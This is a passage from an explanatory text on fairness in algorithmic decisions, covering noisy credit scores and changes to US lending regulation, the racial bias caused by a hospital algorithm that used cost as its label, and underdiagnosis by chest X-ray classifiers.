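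ECOA has an exception for special purpose credit programs, in which a lender offers credit to a class of people who would otherwise struggle to get it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulations under ECOA, states in *12 CFR Part 1002* that an April 2026 rule bars creditors from defining such a class by race, color, national origin or sex, so a for-profit lender can no longer use the exception to set a lower threshold for a racial group.

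### Refused applicants and thin files

Lenders have selective labels, as employers and the police do, but credit records partly solve this problem. A person whom one lender refuses usually has other debts, and a credit bureau records whether they pay them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used this to study American mortgage applicants, starting from TransUnion's records on 50 million people between 2009 and 2017. For each applicant, approved or refused, they checked for a serious default on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within 24 months. More than 90% of the applicants had some loan on file. Among people who did get a mortgage, default on other debts predicted default on the mortgage well.

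They then measured how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, separated defaulters from non-defaulters. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the score ranks a random non-defaulter above a random defaulter. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A second measure, the share of the variation in default risk that the score explains, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for the poorest quarter.

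Either a poor model or poor data could cause this gap. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight, barely reduced the gap. Differences in the files explained about half of it. Minority and low-income applicants more often had "thin" files, with few loans or a short history, or files that showed a past default or only one kind of loan. The rest may come from lenders that do not report missed payments, or from circumstances that make default harder to predict.

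Noise leads to refusals because a lender that distrusts a score falls back on the average. If creditworthiness and noise both follow bell curves, the lender's best estimate for an applicant is

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Take an applicant with a score of 700 from a group that averages 600, and a lender that requires an estimate of 660. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of creditworthiness, w is 0.8, the estimate is 680 and the applicant gets the loan. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, w falls to 0.5, the estimate is 650 and the lender refuses. The applicant may be just as creditworthy in both cases.

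To find out how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson studied borderline applicants. Banks lend more freely in poorer areas just before regulators examine them under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve those areas. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. These borrowers defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. This comparison is Becker's outcome test applied at the margin, where infra-marginality cannot distort it, and it gives no sign that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard.

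Approval rates still differed widely, at about 35% for minority applicants and over 50% for others. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the market, the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. If their scores were as precise as everyone else's, the model predicts that their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people who deserved a loan. For low-income applicants, the gap would narrow by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because more precise scores would also reveal more bad risks.

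The estimates depend on some strong assumptions. Blattner and Nelson inferred race from names and addresses and used incomes estimated by a credit bureau's algorithm, and their evidence on borderline borrowers comes from refinancing in poorer areas. The direct comparison of scores and defaults needs fewer assumptions and supports the same conclusion.

A single cause can make a classifier fail both tests. Imprecise data about a group raise its false negative rate and lower its approval rate. Better data would help with both, as better predictions would have in the New York weapon stops, but changing a threshold does not make the credit files any more precise. The problem also perpetuates itself, because a person whom lenders refuse has no chance to build the record that would get them approved.

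### When more loans leave a group worse off

Equalizing approval rates would get more people from a disadvantaged group into the credit system. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether it would leave the group better off. Hardt was one of the researchers. In their model, a borrower who repays gains credit score and a borrower who defaults loses it. The change in a group's average score is

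Σ (share of the group at score x) × (approval rate at x) × (expected change for a borrower at x)

For a simulation with the same 2003 credit data, they assumed a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. A borrower with a chance ρ of repaying can then expect a change of

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

which is zero when ρ is two-thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average.

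The bank is usually more cautious than this, since it can lose the whole loan but earns only interest. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it wants borrowers to have at least an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers with a chance between 67% and 80% would benefit from loans that the bank does not want to make. A fairness requirement that extends lending to them is therefore helpful, but it becomes harmful if it also extends lending to borrowers below 67%.

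In the simulation with a cost ratio of four, demographic parity made the bank lend to so many risky Black borrowers that the group's average score fell. Equal opportunity raised Black borrowers' average score by about as much as maximizing profit alone did. With a cost ratio of ten, the bank lent so cautiously to everyone that even demographic parity did not lower Black borrowers' average score.

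The earlier example with groups A and B works the same way. If the lender approves only people with high scores in group B, 12 borrowers repay and three default, and the group's average score rises by 4.5 points. Also approving people with middle scores, two-thirds of whom repay, doesn't change the group's average. To match group A's approval rate of 40%, the lender has to add seven people with low scores, about five of whom will default. The group's average then falls by 2.2 points.

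A small group is at particular risk because a bank that has to use one approval rate for both groups loses less by moving the small group's rate toward the large group's than by doing the reverse. In the simulation, Black people made up 18% of the population and white people 82%.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can also cause too much lending, and that in some populations it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness requirement. This reduction can happen when the group contains both very good and very bad risks, so that the bank's ordinary threshold already approves most of the people who would repay. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower approval rate.

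The result is a good reason not to impose equal approval rates on a lender without looking at who gets the extra loans, but a weaker reason to dismiss the comparison of approval rates. In the model, the bank knows each person's chance of repayment. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank underestimates a group's scores, both fairness requirements are more likely to help, because the bank was refusing people who would have gained from a loan. The model also covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless to the applicant. In reality, a refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender, or lose a job because they can't buy a car.

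Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender chooses the threshold that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score while keeping lost profit within a limit. This requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers, and the lender would still have to set a threshold for a particular group.

### How lenders test their models

Lenders rely mainly on the impact test, comparing approval rates with the same kind of ratio that employers use. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race and sex, but Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally forbids other lenders from asking. Those other lenders have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, much as Blattner and Nelson did, so errors in the estimates carry over into the ratios.

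An approval ratio can also miss a difference in price. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in each of two groups, but gives its best interest rate to 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The approval ratio is still 1. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, argue that auditors should measure such decisions in the tiers that lenders use. The usual shortcut is to compare one tier with all the others combined. Here it would show the gap in the best rate, but it would treat an expensive loan and a refusal as the same outcome.

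If a ratio is low, the lender can look for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts about as well but has a less unequal effect. The search usually goes like this:

1. Find the inputs that contribute most to the gap between groups and least to the accuracy of the predictions.
2. Train many alternative models that drop or replace those inputs or use different settings.
3. Test every model on data that it has not seen, and record its accuracy and its approval ratios.
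4. Compare the best alternatives with the current model.

Such a search often succeeds because many different models can predict almost equally well. For example, a lender might replace a model that has an AUC of 0.750 and an approval ratio of 0.74 with one that has an AUC of 0.748 and a ratio of 0.83. The finished model does not use anyone's group, so the lender avoids the disparate treatment that separate thresholds involve. The lender should still check which inputs improved the ratio, since the hair-length example from hiring shows that a model can do so by rewarding an irrelevant trait.

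The best public record of a search for a less discriminatory model concerns Upstart, an online lending company whose model uses applicants' education and employment as well as their credit files. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay more for a loan through Upstart than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

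The firm monitoring Upstart published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It compared approval rates and prices across groups, checked whether any input was a proxy for race, and searched for less discriminatory models. It found a gap in approvals for Black applicants and identified alternative models that would narrow it. But the firm and Upstart could not agree on whether an alternative with slightly lower measured accuracy was good enough to replace the current model, and the final report did not resolve the disagreement.

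Neither test could have settled that disagreement. Someone has to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up for a given improvement in the approval ratio, and whether a small difference in accuracy is real or due to chance. Selective labels make the second question harder. An alternative model would approve some people the current one refuses, and the lender has no repayment records for them.

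### The effects test and its removal

Lenders developed searches for less discriminatory alternatives with disparate-impact liability in mind, since the third step of the legal test is whether such an alternative exists. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, but from 1977 its implementing rule, Regulation B, said that Congress had intended an "effects test", borrowed from *Griggs*, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. A lender could probably keep that requirement if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for the amount of credit involved.

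In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test, after Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to reduce their use of disparate impact. The proposal received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The CFPB published the final rule with almost no changes on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The CFPB says the rule provides that "ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact liability".

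The main reason is the statute's wording. Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* explains that the Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Fair Housing Act because those statutes contain language about effects. The CFPB concluded that ECOA has no such language and only prohibits discrimination on the listed grounds. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that the bureau also declined to rely on the legislative history cited in the old regulation.

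The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group which opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that it contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators, including the CFPB itself under three earlier administrations. The textual argument is serious, but Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

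Courts may read ECOA differently from the rule, because since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns that private plaintiffs can still sue under ECOA and advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact. Such suits are now harder to win, though, because ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

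Disparate treatment remains illegal, as does deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the rule does not change the act. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, business loans and personal loans like those Upstart arranges.

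For those loans, federal regulation now forbids different score cutoffs for different groups, which are the simplest way to equalize error rates. It also no longer treats unequal approval rates as a possible violation, and it has not replaced that test with one for unequal error rates. A lender whose scoring leads it to reject creditworthy Black applicants twice as often as creditworthy white applicants does not violate federal credit regulations unless it intended that result.

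State law can still apply to such a lender. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its automated lending decisions. One of its models had used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules that cover credit.

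The European Union still prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, unless the lender can justify the practice. From December 2, 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, to examine their data for bias. Grazioso and colleagues observe that the act does not specify how to measure bias.

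## Choosing patients for extra care

A hospital can find out what every patient cost in the following year, including those it left out of a program. It can therefore calculate every error rate, unlike a lender, which lacks records on the people it refused. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that knowing these error rates is not enough. The algorithm it examined predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. But the program was for people who needed care, and selecting them by predicted cost passed over sick Black patients.

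### The program and its algorithm

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs for patients with complex illnesses. These programs provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, which should catch problems before they become emergencies. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

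The algorithm in the study uses a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The claims show the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The algorithm does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients in the top 45%.

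Cost is a proxy label, a stand-in for something the data do not contain, in this case the need for care. It is a natural choice because, as Ziad Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it summarizes a person's needs efficiently and is available in many datasets without any cleaning. The programs also exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

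### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The scores were well calibrated to costs. Among patients with a median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

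Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anemia. These measurements are useful because a count of conditions includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed.

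Northpointe had defended COMPAS similarly, arguing that its predictions were equally good for both groups. The hospital's algorithm passes a calibration test if the outcome is cost but fails if it is health.

This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. The system also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Overall, Black patients cost 12% more than white patients, but they had 58% more active chronic conditions.

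Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other kinds of cause. Poorer patients may lack the transportation, child care or time off work they need to see a doctor. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care. The study cannot determine how much each cause contributes, but any of them would make cost understate need, much as rearrest understates reoffending when the police catch fewer offenders.

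### A perfect predictor of the wrong thing

Suppose a health system has 1,000 patients in each of two groups. In group A, 200 patients need extra care, and in group B, 300 do. The program has 500 places, enough for all of them. But the system spends less on group B, so the 500 most expensive patients are 280 from group A and 220 from group B. Assume the 280 include everyone in need in group A, and the 220 are all in need.

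| Policy | Places (A, B) | In need without a place (A, B) | Places for people not in need (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of cost | 280, 220 | 0, 80 | 80, 0 |
| Equal selection rates | 250, 250 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 |
| Perfect predictor of need | 200, 300 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The perfect predictor of cost passes every version of the mistreatment test because it makes no errors on its own label, cost. Measured against need, the same decisions have a false negative rate of zero in group A and 27% in group B, and a false positive rate of 10% in group A and zero in group B. More accurate predictions of cost would not close these gaps. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

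Selecting at equal rates does better in this example, but it still leaves 50 people in group B without the care they need and gives 50 places to people in group A who do not need them. The perfect predictor of need fails the impact test because it selects 20% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.67.

A classifier can pass both tests and still be wrong about who needs care. If the 500 most expensive patients included 250 from each group, a perfect predictor of cost would select both groups at equal rates and make no errors against its label. But it would leave out 50 people in need, all of them in group B.

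At the real hospital, equalizing selection rates would have made matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of the records with scores in the top 3%. The algorithm therefore selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. To equalize the rates, the hospital would have had to give fewer places to Black patients, who were already sicker than white patients with the same scores.

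### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of the problem. They compared white patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it, and swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict. It also replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients, but never replaced a healthy patient of either race with a sicker white one.

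In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, all in the same way and without race as an input. Each model had a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores, in data not used for training.

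| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but almost as good at finding patients with avoidable costs. Avoidable costs matter here because these programs mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care.

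Doctors did little to correct the original algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each group of similar scores, enrolling the same share of each group as the doctors did, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had enrolled the same total number of patients but chosen those with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%.

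The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, counting 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need separate thresholds for each race or a fairness constraint during training.

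A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it misses illnesses that doctors have not found. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illnesses. The programs are also based on the assumption that the sickest patients will benefit most, which is not always true. A patient with one badly managed illness may gain more from a nurse's help than a patient with five illnesses under control. To choose patients by benefit, a health system would have to estimate how each one would do with and without the program.

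### Newer work on choosing labels

Three later papers discuss this case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets a place. Extra inputs can do harm when the label is a proxy. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are as ill as everyone else but see doctors less often. Adding distance to the model would make its predictions of cost more accurate but also move these patients down the list.

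*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for choosing between labels before building a full model. The researchers took 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They attached each of the three labels to these patients and compared the method's bias measure by race. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. A check that needs so little data would be useful to a health system considering a new tool. However, the method can only rank the labels it receives, so someone still has to think of a better one and collect the data for it.

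*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) calls the case a "proxy failure" and argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost, because cost is well measured and predictable. This is true of a check that pools all patients, but comparing health by race at each score is also fairly conventional, and it revealed the problem. That comparison was difficult to make because most such algorithms are proprietary and few people outside the companies had the data. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the inputs, predictions and outcomes.

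### Selection rates as an alarm

As with detention rates, an auditor can treat a gap in selection rates as a reason to check the label, without trying to close the gap.

At the hospital, the four-fifths rule would have flagged adverse impact on the wrong group, white patients, because they were selected at 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. The hospital would naturally respond that Black patients were sicker. To test that defense, it would have to compare the health of Black and white patients with similar scores, and it would find that the algorithm had selected too few Black patients.

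Average need can mislead the auditor, because the program is for the sickest patients and the racial gap in severe illness may be much wider than the gap in average health. Black patients at the hospital had about 1.6 times as many chronic conditions as white patients on average, and the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often, so the selection rates could seem to match need. But 7% of Black patients had diabetes with complications, compared with 2% of white patients.

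Equal selection rates can also be a warning sign if other evidence suggests that one group is sicker. In the example with 250 places for each group, neither the decisions nor the cost records would look wrong, but a health survey that found more illness in group B would give the auditor a reason to question the label.

### Federal rules since July 2026

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. For decades, Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations also prohibited selection methods with discriminatory effects. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a final rule that ended this disparate-impact liability immediately. The Justice Department had made a similar change to its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

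HHS says the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals to balance patients by race to avoid investigation. It will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence when investigating intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, HHS issued the rule without inviting public comment. Individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so enforcement by HHS was the main remedy. When the Justice Department changed its rule, the National Health Law Program warned in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to identify and remedy.

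The concern about racial balancing has some basis, since a hospital that equalized its selection rates would have to choose some patients because of their race. But the repair that Obermeyer and colleagues tried with the manufacturer did not use race to choose patients. The old rule could have given a hospital a reason to look for such a repair. Under the new rule, a hospital that uses cost as a label without meaning to disadvantage anyone does not violate Title VI.

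The main federal rule for clinical algorithms is now Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers sex, age and disability as well as race, color and national origin. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines as any tools, automated or not, that an organization uses to support clinical decisions. These include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare, so the regulation probably covers the algorithm in the study.

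The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) sets out three duties for organizations that receive federal health funding:

- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

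The last two duties took effect in May 2025. Whether they apply depends on a tool's inputs, but the fault in the hospital's algorithm was in its label. Because the algorithm used age and sex, a hospital would have to identify it and try to reduce the risk. If the developer removed age and sex but kept cost as the label, only the general ban would apply. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The rule also does not require a hospital to compare selection rates or error rates.

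McDermott's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that HHS declined to place the responsibility on developers. So hospitals are responsible for tools whose labels they did not choose. They could ask the developer what a score predicts and compare the score with their own medical records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, though a small clinic might have too few patients to see a difference.

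In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest remains in force, including the section on decision tools. It is less clear whether Section 1557 still prohibits unintended racial effects. The statute takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and HHS's Title VI regulations no longer mention such effects. The duty to reduce the risk of discrimination remains, and its wording does not require proof of intent.

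## Reading chest X-rays

Diagnosis is the strongest case for the disparate mistreatment test. A patient either has fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or does not, so a label can record the condition itself, whereas cost is only a proxy for need. Diseases are also more common in some groups than in others. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) uses X-rays from a Boston hospital in which pleural effusion appears in 27% of the images of white patients and 16% of those of Black patients.

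Nobody would gain if a classifier reported effusions equally often in Black and white patients. Of 1,000 X-rays from each group, 270 from white patients and 160 from Black patients show an effusion, so equal rates would require at least 110 wrong readings. The classifier would have to miss effusions in white patients or report them in Black patients who have none. Equalizing hiring rates at least gives jobs to people who want them, but a healthy patient gains nothing from being diagnosed with an effusion.

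### Sick patients marked "no finding"

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on three public collections of X-rays, and on all three combined.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
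| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Each classifier received only the image and gave a score for each disease on a list and for "no finding", meaning none of those diseases is present. The researchers defined underdiagnosis as marking a sick patient "no finding". The positive class here is "no finding", so the underdiagnosis rate is a false positive rate. They had in mind a hospital that uses the classifier to decide which patients a doctor sees first, where a sick patient marked "no finding" would wait longer.

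Only the Boston collection records race and insurance. There, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the estimate for patients over 80 came from very few images, and that hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

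Glocker and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the Boston data and set its cutoff so that it marked 20% of all sick patients "no finding". These are the rates by race and sex:

| | White | Asian | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients marked "no finding" | 19% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 21% |
| Healthy patients marked as sick | 25% | 26% | 20% | 26% | 22% |

### Missed disease and false alarms

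The two rows of the table need separate comparisons because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. A patient whom the classifier wrongly clears may go untreated, while a patient with a false alarm sees a doctor, who can use other evidence to correct the mistake.

The overall misclassification rate would hide the gap in missed disease, since it works out to about 23% for Black patients and 21% for white patients.

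Measuring the two error rates separately also helps identify why a classifier does worse on one group. If a group's X-rays were simply harder to read, that group should have both more missed disease and more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. They concluded that the classifiers were biased toward labeling these patients healthy.

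The results differ again for the false discovery rate. Among the X-rays that Glocker's classifier marked "no finding", about 36% of those from Black patients and 39% of those from white patients had a disease label. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal for women and young patients, who did better than men and older patients on this measure. Fewer young patients are ill, so a "no finding" result is more often right for them. This reassures a doctor reading the result but does not help a young patient whose illness the classifier missed.

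### Labels from written reports

Software labeled these hundreds of thousands of images by searching the radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. A label may be wrong because the software misread the report or because the radiologist misread the X-ray.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues checked for the first kind of error in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). A radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had marked "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Some of the classifiers' apparent false alarms must therefore have been real disease. The labels were about equally accurate for each sex and race, but least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. The radiologist did not check reports that the software had marked as showing disease. The number of those reports is the denominator of the underdiagnosis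 rate, so the rate's accuracy remains uncertain.

The second kind of error is harder to detect. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) point out in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the test images came from the same records as the training images, so they would contain the same bias. As with unrecorded reoffending in the COMPAS data, a classifier that detects illnesses the doctors missed appears to raise false alarms, and one that copies the doctors appears perfect.

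Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' mistakes. They argued that the classifiers add to those mistakes by also missing patients whom doctors had diagnosed. The false alarm rates partly support this argument. An accurate classifier would presumably raise more false alarms in a group whose illnesses doctors overlook, but the underdiagnosed groups generally had fewer. Biased labels may therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

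Better labels would do more to settle the question than further argument. Zhang and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with events that hospitals record reliably, such as deaths and long stays. Among patients with the same score, length of stay varied with age, but hospitals may keep older patients longer for other reasons.

### Who was scanned

The groups may also differ in which patients had X-rays and what illnesses those patients had. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised this kind of objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, as did Bernhardt and colleagues, and the original researchers published a reply to both.

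Some diseases are harder to see on an X-ray than others. The patients whom the classifiers missed had more lung lesions and fewer effusions than sick patients in general. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of effusions and 40% of lesions. If 80 of 100 sick patients in group A have effusions and 20 have lesions, the classifier misses 16 patients. If 50 of 100 sick patients in group B have effusions and 50 have lesions, it misses 25. The underdiagnosis rates are unequal even though the classifier misses each disease at the same rate in both groups.

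The records are also incomplete. The Boston hospital's data include race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that Black patients are less likely than white patients to get diagnostic imaging in an emergency department, after adjusting for other differences. Patients who never had an X-ray have no label, so the selective labels problem arises here too.

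Glocker and colleagues tested how much the mix of patients mattered by drawing new test sets from the original images, repeating some, so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease frequencies.

| Boston data | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients marked "no finding", original test set | 19% | 25% |
| Sick patients marked "no finding", adjusted test set | 20% | 21% |
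| Effusions missed, original test set | 16% | 21% |
| Effusions missed, adjusted test set | 15% | 20% |

The adjustment removed most of the first gap and none of the second. Even when differences in age and disease frequency explain a gap, the harm remains, because a hospital has to treat patients with the ages and illnesses they have. The explanation is more useful for choosing a repair. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, developers can correct for these differences by reweighting the training data or changing the cutoffs, but if doctors have systematically mislabeled a group's images, someone has to relabel them.

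### One cutoff for everyone

In the Boston data, the "no finding" score was equally informative about Black and white patients, with an AUC of 0.85 for both. The two groups' ROC curves have nearly the same shape, but a single cutoff falls at a different point on each, so it can produce unequal errors, as with infra-marginality in police searches. Glocker and colleagues therefore say that the classifier performs differently for Black patients, which doesn't necessarily mean it performs worse.

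That distinction would matter little to a sick patient whom the classifier clears. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is less common in one group, because sick people in that group need treatment as much as other sick people do.

A hospital could easily equalize those rates by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but this would make false alarms more unequal. The hospital would also need to know every patient's group and set many cutoffs. The Boston data include two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance, which makes 180 combinations. Many of these contain too few patients for a reliable cutoff.

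A new cutoff would also not help a group whose scores are less informative. Patients under 20 had the highest underdiagnosis rate in Boston, but Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers were much worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones among older patients. Moving the cutoff might help the young patients, but the older ones need better labels or a better classifier.

### Levelling down

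Suppose a classifier misses 10% of disease cases in group A and 20% in group B, with the same false alarm rate in both. A developer could equalize the miss rates by making the classifier ignore one in nine of the cases it detects in group A. This change, known as levelling down, would let the classifier pass the disparate mistreatment test with a 20% miss rate in both groups, but it would harm patients in group A without helping anyone in group B.

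Zhang and colleagues compared nine ways of making X-ray classifiers fairer. Three of the methods penalize a classifier during training when its scores differ between groups among patients with the same label. A large enough penalty equalized the error rates, but it also made the classifier worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones in every group and made its scores less well calibrated. No method did better for the worst-served group than training the classifier on equal numbers of images from each group.

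Zhang and colleagues suggest minimax fairness as an alternative. Of all the available classifiers h, it selects the one whose highest group error rate is lowest:

minimize over h: max over g of error(h, g)

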